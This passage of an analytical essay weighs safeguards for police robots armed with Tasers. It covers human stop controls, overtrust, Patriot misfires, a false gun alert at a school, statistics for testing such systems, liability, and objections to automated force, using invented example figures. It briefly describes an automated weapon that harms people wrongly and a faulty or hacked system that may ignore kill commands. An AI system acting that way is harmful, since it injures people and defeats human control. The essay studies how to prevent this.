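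After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at the F-18.

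He had either forgotten or never known that "ready" amounted to permission to fire. An officer could make the same mistake with a police robot. Suppose the robot has already decided to shock the man, and the officer then switches its Taser back on, intending only to be prepared. If the robot kept its old decision, switching on the Taser would fire it. The robot should instead make a new decision and start a new waiting period.

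Hawley's review found that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to supervise it, and had not recognized that watching an automated weapon is a different job from operating one. The general who requested the review asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to *Not by widgets alone* in the Armed Forces Journal, he was also concerned that crews hadn't taken in what was on their displays. A robot's partner on a quiet night shift would face a milder version of the same problem.

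Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, but this doesn't show how often crews failed to intervene. The count leaves out any cases in which an operator stopped the system from firing at a friendly aircraft, because no engagement took place. A police department that recorded only shocks would likewise have no record of the ones its officers prevented.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

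In Baltimore County, people caught a software mistake within two minutes, but police still pointed guns at a student. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice when Omnilert's software mistook the way he held his hand for a grip on a gun.

Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what happened next:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert issued an alert for review.
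- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local police precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

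Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet in his pocket.

The cancellation worked as the district designed it, since nobody took further action within Omnilert's system. But other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, for information only. The principal passed on the alert 11 minutes after the safety team had cancelled it. Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, a summary of news coverage, reports that the principal hadn't seen the cancellation. The resource officer then relayed the warning by telephone. The patrol officers received a report of a person with a weapon, although the original alert was for a possible gun, which three people had ruled out.

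An armed robot could cause the same problem if it shares what it detects. Suppose it tells the dispatcher that the man in the kitchen has a knife, but its partner sees that he is holding a phone and presses stop. This disables the Taser, but an officer on the way to the house may still expect a knife and arrive with his gun drawn. The stop control should also send a correction to everyone who received the warning, and the dispatcher should have to confirm that officers have heard it.

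The district later said it would retrain staff, according to The Baltimore Banner. Training might help a principal remember to check for a cancellation, but marking the original alert as cancelled wherever someone might read it would be safer, because nobody would have to find a second message.

### When officers stop other officers

In many places, police officers have a duty to stop a colleague who uses excessive force. How often they do so would give a rough idea of how often a robot's human partner would step in. That rate is hard to measure for the same reason as with Patriot. When an officer quietly pulls a colleague away, there may be no complaint, injury or report to count.

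Most of the available figures describe what officers believe they would do. In a survey that Police1 published, 86% of officers who had taken intervention training were confident about responding to a colleague's excessive force. They were more concerned about intervening with supervisors than with peers. Officers who report confidence may still not step in during a struggle, and those who overestimate themselves may be less inclined to practise.

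The best-known course is Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), which grew out of a programme that New Orleans police set up after several incidents, some involving excessive force. More than 400 American agencies have adopted it, but Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* says there is limited rigorous evidence that the training changes what officers do, as opposed to what they say about themselves. Its researchers are running a randomized trial that compares uses of force and complaints between groups of officers assigned to take the course and groups that are not.

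New Jersey required officers across the state to take ABLE and a separate course in de-escalation. The National Policing Institute (2021) evaluated the effort with surveys that drew between 12,623 and 17,036 responses. Surveys that large can measure attitudes precisely, but if force fell after officers had taken both courses, it would be hard to tell which course was responsible. Research on police reform has also concentrated on other measures. AIR (2025), an American research institute, found 18 sufficiently rigorous studies of reforms meant to reduce force or complaints, and more than half examined body cameras.

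Stopping a robot should be easier than stopping a colleague in one respect, because a robot has no rank or friends in the department and won't refuse to back the officer up next week. But an officer who defers to supervisors may also defer to a machine that her department has introduced as more accurate than she is. A robot's mistakes may also be harder to see coming. A colleague who is losing his temper usually shouts or tenses up first, which gives others time to step in, but a robot looks the same whether or not it is about to shock the wrong person.

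### Ways to help a partner disagree

Most research on overtrust has involved harmless decisions, as Holbrook and colleagues point out, so a department would have to retest any remedy with officers making decisions about force. Four remedies have at least some supporting evidence.

One option is to tell people how reliable the machine is. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the AI adviser had been extensively tested and others that it was still in testing. The better description raised the rate at which people changed their answers by only 1.7 percentage points. The effect was larger among cadets, who changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. The figures for the comparable public sample were 11.7% and 11.4%. A warning about reliability may work only on people who have learned to use it. These descriptions applied to the adviser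 as a whole. A robot that reported its uncertainty about each object might have a larger effect, but only if its confidence scores were calibrated.

Another approach is to have the human judge before hearing from the machine. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think for themselves reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring people to deliberate before the AI gives advice, or having it give advice only on request. But their own participants always answered first and still changed most of the answers that the robot contradicted, so committing to an answer first is not enough.

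For a police robot, this idea conflicts with the advice to announce "knife, right hand", which directs the officer where to look but also suggests what she will see. "Check his right hand", together with the vibrating control, would direct her attention without suggesting what she will find. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports the general approach. It found that the most effective designs prompt people to question a system's output and verify it independently, and that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely.

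Drills with deliberate failures may also help by keeping officers from trusting the robot too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a robot could therefore make an officer less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Suppose better software halves the wrong triggers from 100 to 50, but the officer now sees so few mistakes that she recognizes 30% of them instead of 60%. If she still reacts in time to 80% of those she recognizes, wrongful shocks fall from 52 to 38. They would have fallen to 26 if she had still recognized 60%.

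Training officers' judgement might help even if the training doesn't involve a machine. A randomized trial with the Chicago Police Department tested a course called Situational Decision-Making. J-PAL, a research network, reports that officers who took the course processed ambiguous scenes more thoroughly. Officers who habitually look for a second explanation may be more likely to notice a phone, but the trial didn't test whether they would stick to their judgement when a robot contradicted them.

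Reducing the partner's workload is the least certain remedy. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which had more obscured aircraft and less time, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after the AI's advice. Those rounds always came last, so tiredness or familiarity may also have contributed. An officer who is also calming the woman on the floor would probably rely on the robot more than one who only supervises it. But Patriot's crews had too little to do for most of their shift. A department might do better to give the partner ordinary police work between calls, then free her from other tasks whenever the robot is armed.

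### Partners who stop justified force

A partner can also interrupt too readily. In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted them. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept wrong advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice. Some of them may have been confident in their first answer rather than suspicious of the AI, but the reason would make no difference to the woman on the kitchen floor.

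People may distrust a machine's moral judgement even when they would trust it to detect a weapon. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, participants received advice on moral dilemmas from a robot or a human. Several said that a computer couldn't understand right and wrong, and nobody advised by the robot reported following it blindly. A partner with the same attitude might accept that the man has a knife but still stop the robot because she thinks a machine shouldn't decide to hurt him. Training on the robot's accuracy wouldn't change her mind, so a department should find out whether she has such objections before assigning her to the job.

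Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who fears blame may therefore prefer to do nothing. Depending on the type of control, she may withhold consent too often or veto too late.

Rejecting a machine's output can also lead to unjustified force. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and fired. If a police robot's human partner can stop it but never order it to fire, she can't make this mistake with the robot's weapon. But she still has her own gun, and might draw it if she thinks the robot should have fired.

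The earlier comparison of veto and consent assumed that the partner never objected to justified force. Suppose instead that a partner with a veto stops 48 of the 100 wrong triggers and 20 of the 80 right ones. She still does more good than harm unless a missed trigger is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong one. But if she stopped 48% of the right ones too, her judgement would add nothing, because the department could get the same result by disabling the Taser at random 48% of the times the robot tried to fire.

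So to judge partners, a department has to know how often they press stop when the robot is right and how often when it is wrong, not just how often they press it overall. Patrols will provide too few cases for each officer, because the robot so rarely tries to fire. Staged drills can provide more, but they need to include both correct and mistaken attempts to fire. If every drill contained a mistake, officers would learn to press stop without checking whether the robot was right.

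Even drills give only a rough idea of one officer's ability. If she catches 12 of 20 staged mistakes, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The department could estimate the average for all its partners much more precisely by combining their results. It shouldn't collect extra data by having the robot falsely announce a knife on real calls, because an officer who believed the announcement might draw her gun.

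## Combining the safeguards and judging the result

In the running example, the stricter gate leaves the robot with 100 wrong triggers in 100,000 encounters. The partner stops 48 of them, so 52 people still get a wrongful shock. How many of these people suffer a serious injury depends on the weapon:

serious injuries = wrong triggers × share not interrupted × chance of serious injury from the weapon

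Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Taser seriously injures or kills 2% of the people it is used on, and a firearm 60%. With all its safeguards, the robot would seriously injure

100 × 0.52 × 0.02 = 1.04

or about one person.

| Robot | Wrongful uses of force | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm, no gate or partner | 999 | 599 |
| Firearm, gate only | 100 | 60 |
| Firearm, gate and partner | 52 | 31 |
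| Taser, no gate or partner | 999 | 20 |
| Taser, gate and partner | 52 | 1 |

Replacing the firearm with a Taser reduces injuries the most, by a factor of 30. The gate reduces them by a factor of ten and the partner by a factor of about two. Together, the three safeguards cut the total from 599 to one.

That comparison is misleading, though, because no department would put the first robot on patrol. The realistic alternative is officers without an armed robot, who would use force wrongly 200 times under the earlier assumption. The robot's partner is also an officer and can still make such mistakes. Unless the robot's presence leads her to use less force, its 52 wrongful shocks, one a week if the encounters span a year, would add to her mistakes rather than replace them.

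### When one fault weakens several safeguards

Multiplying the figures works only if each one still holds when the other safeguards are in place. The partner's 60% chance of recognizing a mistake depends on a reasonable view of the scene. If she waits outside and sees only the picture from the robot's camera, a blur that causes the software to misidentify a phone as a knife will often mislead her too. If she recognizes 20% of the mistakes and reacts in time to 80% of those, she stops 16 of every 100, and the robot wrongly shocks 84 people instead of 52.

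The gate can also make the partner look less effective, because it tends to remove the mistakes that are easiest to recognize. Suppose she would recognize 60% of the original 999 wrong triggers, including 65% of the 899 that the gate blocks. She would then recognize only about 15 of the 100 that get through and stop 12, leaving 88. A department that tested its partners on the ungated robot's mistakes would badly overestimate how well they would catch the mistakes that get past the gate.

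Designers can also weaken one safeguard because they trust another. If they relied on the partner and loosened the gate until it let through 200 wrong triggers, 104 wrongful shocks would still get past her, more than the stricter gate alone would allow.

Some failures could disable several safeguards at once. Defense One (2015) points out that Patriot's operators in 2003 could physically reach the system and disable it after it shot down friendly aircraft. Without that access, a faulty or hacked weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. A software kill switch would help only if the communications link worked and the system still obeyed commands. If a police robot's force criteria, time limit and stop control all run on one computer, a single fault could disable all three. Loading the robot with only one Taser cartridge would still limit it to one shot until someone reloaded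 it.

If the department sends the robot to twice as many similar encounters, the number of wrongful shocks doubles, from 52 to 104, or from 84 to 168 with the badly placed partner. The error rate per encounter stays the same, so a department that reported only the rate would hide the increase.

### The people the robot fails to help

Force is justified in 100 of the 100,000 encounters. The gated robot tries to use it in 80 of those 100, and if its partner mistakenly stops 20 of these attempts, only 60 justified uses of force remain. These lost interventions can cancel much of the benefit from the safeguards.

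Without the stricter gate, the robot with a Taser and a partner who never stops justified force would wrongly shock about 520 people and seriously injure about ten. The gate reduces these figures to 52 and one, but it also blocks 19 justified shocks. If half of those would each have prevented a serious injury, the gate would allow nine or ten serious injuries, roughly as many as it prevents.

The gate prevents almost no serious injuries, but it spares about 470 people a painful and unjustified shock. With a firearm, the same gate would prevent about 280 serious injuries, so the case for it would be much stronger. A department therefore can't judge a gate without saying which weapon it controls and whether a wrongful shock counts as a harm when the person recovers.

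The partner improves the case for arming the robot. Without her, the gated robot did better than an unarmed one only if a missed trigger was at least 1.25 times as harmful as a wrong one. With her, there are 52 wrong triggers and 80 right ones, so that threshold falls to 0.65. It rises to 1.05 if she sees only the camera's picture, and to 0.87 if she sees the scene properly but stops 20 justified shocks. The harm scores used to assess the gate made a missed trigger only a ninth as harmful as a wrong one, and under those scores the unarmed robot would still be better.

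An unarmed robot may also prevent some of the officers' own mistakes. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes a drone that police in Chula Vista, California, sent to a report of a man waving a gun. Its operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. An unarmed robot in the kitchen could likewise let its operator see that a "gun" was a phone.

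### How many clean trials a department needs

A department could test the robot by running many trials and counting wrongful shocks. If there are none in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate *p* that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons whose patients have had no complications so far. A department needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. One failure in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

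Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow about 100 wrongful shocks in the running example. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to show that there would be fewer than ten, and about 300,000 to show directly that the robot seriously injures fewer than one person per 100,000 encounters. Nobody could ethically run those 300,000 trials with a live weapon.

The department could instead test the software, the partner and the weapon separately and multiply the resulting bounds on their failure rates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. But if the safeguards fail together, multiplying can make the robot look much safer than it is. The department would therefore also need to test the robot and its partner together, with a Taser that clicks instead of firing.

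A good system may fail such a test. The robot and partner in the example wrongly shock someone in about one of every 1,900 encounters that don't justify force, which is roughly half the allowed rate. Yet they would have only about a 21% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. A larger test that allowed a few failures would be fairer.

Repeating a failed test until the robot passes would make the result meaningless. A robot with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each test, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts even if its developers changed nothing. The department should fix the number of trials beforehand and publish every result.

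The trials also have to be independent and representative. Running 30 staged scenes 100 times each mostly shows how the robot handles those 30 scenes. If deaf people appear in only 90 of the 3,000 trials, finding no errors in those 90 shows that the robot's error rate with them is probably below 3.3%. If the developers update the classifier, the old trials are weak evidence about the new version.

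The partner would see only about three mistakes in 3,000 unselected trials, so the department would have to test her in staged drills. With about 400 independent mistakes spread across all its partners, the department could estimate what share of mistakes they stop, to within about five percentage points.

Someone other than the manufacturer should also run these tests. Knightscope, which makes unarmed patrol robots, claimed that police in Huntington Park, California, had 46% fewer crime reports after using one. Isaacs and colleagues found only sparse evidence that the robot was responsible. They suggest that a government agency may eventually need to test and license police robots before companies can sell them.

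### Logs, reviews and reasons to withdraw the robot

Axon, the company that makes the Taser, asked its ethics board in 2021 to consider a Taser that police could attach to drones and other robots. The board decided against building one, but its plan for supervising a robot with a Taser is the most detailed available. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the safeguards that the board designed for a small trial. A human would make every decision to fire, and standing instructions, such as an order to fire at anyone holding a gun, were ruled out.

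The drone would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. It would record video throughout each incident, even if nobody fired. Every use would lead to an investigation and a public report, and researchers would get data on the drone's accuracy and on how often police used force. An independent audit would check any aiming software for racial and other bias. Axon would need to be able to disable the drones if a police agency misused them.

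A fully autonomous robot would need to record more, because investigators couldn't ask it why it fired. Its log should include the result of each force criterion, the camera images used to assess it, and the times when the warning reached the partner and when she pressed stop. It should also cover encounters in which the robot did not use force. Reviewers should judge whether force was justified before they see the robot's own assessment, since they may defer to it as a partner might.

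A department should decide before the first patrol what would make it withdraw the robot. Some events should be enough by themselves, such as a stop control that fails to cut the Taser's power. Others should be enough only when they reach a set number. If the robot wrongly shocks one person a week on average, four or more wrongful shocks in one week would happen by chance about once a year. If the true rate doubled, this would happen about every seven weeks. Disarming the robot after such a week would therefore catch a serious deterioration fairly soon, but would also cause about one false alarm a year.

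However, this rule only detects when the robot's record gets worse. A robot that shocked one innocent person every week would seldom trigger it. The department also needs a fixed limit on wrongful shocks, and it would have to defend that limit to the people who live where the robot patrols.

### Whether Sinclair's argument holds

Sinclair claims that limits can make up for the shortcomings of a robot that judges a scene at least as well as a patrol officer. The calculation supports the view that limits can reduce harm, as long as the safeguards don't share weaknesses, but the rest of his argument is less well supported.

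The assumption that the robot is as good as an officer seems to conflict with the need to compensate for its shortfalls. The best reply is that two decision-makers can be equally good on average and still make different mistakes. An officer might misjudge a man because she is frightened, while the robot might mistake his phone for a weapon. Limits aimed at the kinds of mistakes the robot makes would then make sense even if it made no more mistakes overall than the officer did.

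But a department mustn't count the limits twice. The original robot has 999 wrong triggers, far more than the officers' 200. The gate reduces that to 100, so the department might say that the gated robot meets Sinclair's assumption. The department can't then also count the gate as compensation for any remaining shortfall.

Sinclair's supporters could also argue that officers are a weak standard to match. Sinclair notes that people struggle to check strict criteria in the heat of the moment. Heller (2023) makes a broader version of this argument about war. He says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and thinks calmly. Real soldiers have biases, strong emotions and physical limits, and Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than they do.

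*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the law of war was designed around human abilities and limitations. One can doubt that a machine fits this framework without believing that humans are especially good. The same argument weakens the case for giving robots the allowance that courts make for officers' split-second decisions.

Isaacs and colleagues argue that rules that constrain police, such as limits on how long they may detain someone, should generally apply to robots too, because the person detained suffers the same harm. Rules that give police extra freedom often don't apply. For example, officers may pat down a suspect to protect themselves, but a remotely controlled robot needs little such protection. They conclude that the standards for robots using force should be far stricter than those for officers. Sinclair instead expects the existing standard to expand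 to cover robots.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a safer system to a reasonable use of force, because courts judge each use of force individually rather than a system's average performance. Sinclair takes Schuller's principle about unpredictability, which concerns whether a weapon system is lawful to use at all, and applies it to whether the robot's use of force is reasonable. Sinclair also says that a robot may lawfully use less-lethal tools as intended if it does so predictably. But predictable force can still be unreasonable, as it would be if a robot shocked everyone who held a dark phone in poor light.

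The milder weapon could still help the department in an individual case, but the partner's presence could make the robot's mistake harder to excuse. If she could see the lit screen from two metres away, a court would have good evidence that a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen it too.

Sinclair's argument works better as advice to a department deciding whether to deploy a robot. For deadly force, he would ask whether the benefit to society outweighs the risk, and the average number of injuries is relevant to that question. He could have applied the same test to Taser robots, comparing them with officers and with an unarmed robot.

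Such a test would also have to cover whether safeguards encourage deployment. Axon's board designed what it considered an ideal set of safeguards, then voted eight to four against even a trial. The four supporters thought a drone with a Taser might replace many police shootings, which had killed more than 1,000 people in the United States the previous year. The majority took this benefit seriously but doubted that real police departments would follow the rules. The proposed trial assumed an ideal department, but a successful product could reach many of the country's roughly 18,000 agencies.

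Less than three weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools, a use the board had never evaluated. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Axon's chief executive not to go public without consulting the board. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. This single case shows that a company can go ahead before its advisers have agreed that the safeguards are good enough, though it doesn't prove that the safeguards caused the announcement.

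### Who pays, and who gets the blame

Sinclair's best answer to the worry about deployment is his strict-liability rule. If a fully autonomous robot wrongly kills or seriously injures someone, the police agency would have to pay even if nobody was careless. The agency could then try to bring the manufacturer into the lawsuit. Sinclair expects the rule to encourage careful programming and procedures, and to discourage smaller departments from buying such robots.

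The strict liability rule covers only death and serious bodily injury, so it would help about one of the 52 people wrongly shocked in the example. The rest would have to rely on ordinary law. The person covered would not have to prove who was at fault, but would still have to show that the force was inappropriate.

Ordinary law might not help them much. Qualified immunity protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. Courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts, and almost any case about an autonomous robot would have new facts. Isaacs and colleagues cite the case of a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. A court had already ruled it unlawful to release a dog on someone lying down, but the court hearing his case decided that this wasn't similar enough.

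A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it is generally liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. That might be easier to prove with a robot, because its written criteria for using force could count as the city's policy. If the robot shocked someone exactly as those criteria specified, the city would find it hard to dismiss the shock as one officer's lapse.

Isaacs and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what went wrong. If police use a working robot maliciously, the police should pay. If the robot malfunctions during a suitable task, the vendor should usually pay, unless police put it somewhere a malfunction was especially dangerous. If the robot completes its task in an unexpected and harmful way, perhaps both should pay. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that operators should bear more liability when robots are more automated, to discourage police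 from leaving difficult judgements to machines.

This incentive makes sense for a department that chooses to buy an autonomous robot, but it would be unfair to the partner if "operator" meant her. In the example, she doesn't recognize 40 of the 52 mistakes that end in a shock, and she reacts too late to the other 12. The log would record 52 cases in which an officer could have pressed stop but didn't do so in time, and a department might find it convenient to blame her for all of them.

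The partner could lose her job or her reputation, though probably not her savings, because departments usually pay legal settlements for their officers. Before blaming her, reviewers should check whether the warning reached her, whether she could see the man's hands and whether most officers would have reacted in time. If most wouldn't have, the fault lies with the waiting period or with the decision to rely on her. If reviewers blamed her anyway, a safeguard meant to protect the public would mainly protect the department.

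Isaacs and colleagues also propose a fund to compensate people harmed by police robots, including those whose constitutional rights were violated without physical injury. Like the American fund for vaccine injuries, it would pay people without requiring them to prove fault. Vendors and police agencies would finance it through a tax, set higher for robots with weaker safeguards or more successful claims against them. This could help all 52 people, not just the one with a serious injury. But a wealthy department might treat the tax as the price of using the robot, so the fund couldn't replace a limit on wrongful shocks.

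### Asaro's case against automating police force

Asaro (2016) objects to giving robots this role at all, so better compensation wouldn't satisfy him. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, he calls the question of how to design a robot that might use violence on people the "deadly design problem". He accepts that a robot might learn to recognize raised hands, but thinks the subtler parts of the law on force would be much harder to build in. He asks researchers who study how people and robots interact to stop designing any robot that uses violent or lethal force on people.

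Narrow criteria for using force only partly answer the technical objection, because the robot still has to recognize which cases are clear. In the example, the gated software gets this wrong 100 times and right 80 times.

Asaro argues in his draft paper on race and policing that even a robot that followed its rules perfectly and had no bias of its own could reproduce racist policing. Departments would probably use records of earlier calls and encounters to decide where to send it. The robot would then spend more time in neighbourhoods that police already patrol heavily, and the records it produced there would seem to justify sending it back.

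The combined calculation does not show this problem. Suppose two districts have equal populations, but the robot attends 80,000 encounters in one and 20,000 in the other. With the same error rate in both, it wrongly shocks about 42 people in the first district and ten in the second. The citywide total is still 52, but someone in the first district is four times as likely to be wrongly shocked, even though the software applies the same rules to everyone.

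Officers' patrols can be just as uneven, so unevenness is not always a reason to prefer officers. A department could also publish the figures for each district and limit how often it sends the robot to any one of them. Isaacs and colleagues think elected lawmakers should make those decisions. Asaro likewise wants communities to help set and enforce the rules on police force, and to have a say in which technology police adopt.

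He doubts that technology alone will make police more accountable. Body cameras have recorded police killings that led to no charges or convictions, so a detailed robot log might not lead to consequences either. A robot could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because the officer can blame the software, the department can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the way police used it. Strict liability would settle who pays first in the most serious cases, but it wouldn't make anyone stop using the robot.

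Asaro also questions whether a machine should ever be allowed to make such a decision. As with Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons, a lower injury rate doesn't answer this objection, because the objection applies to the 80 justified shocks as well as the 52 wrongful ones. Requiring the partner's consent would partly answer it, provided that she judged each case herself and didn't just approve what the robot proposed. The robot would then no longer be fully autonomous.
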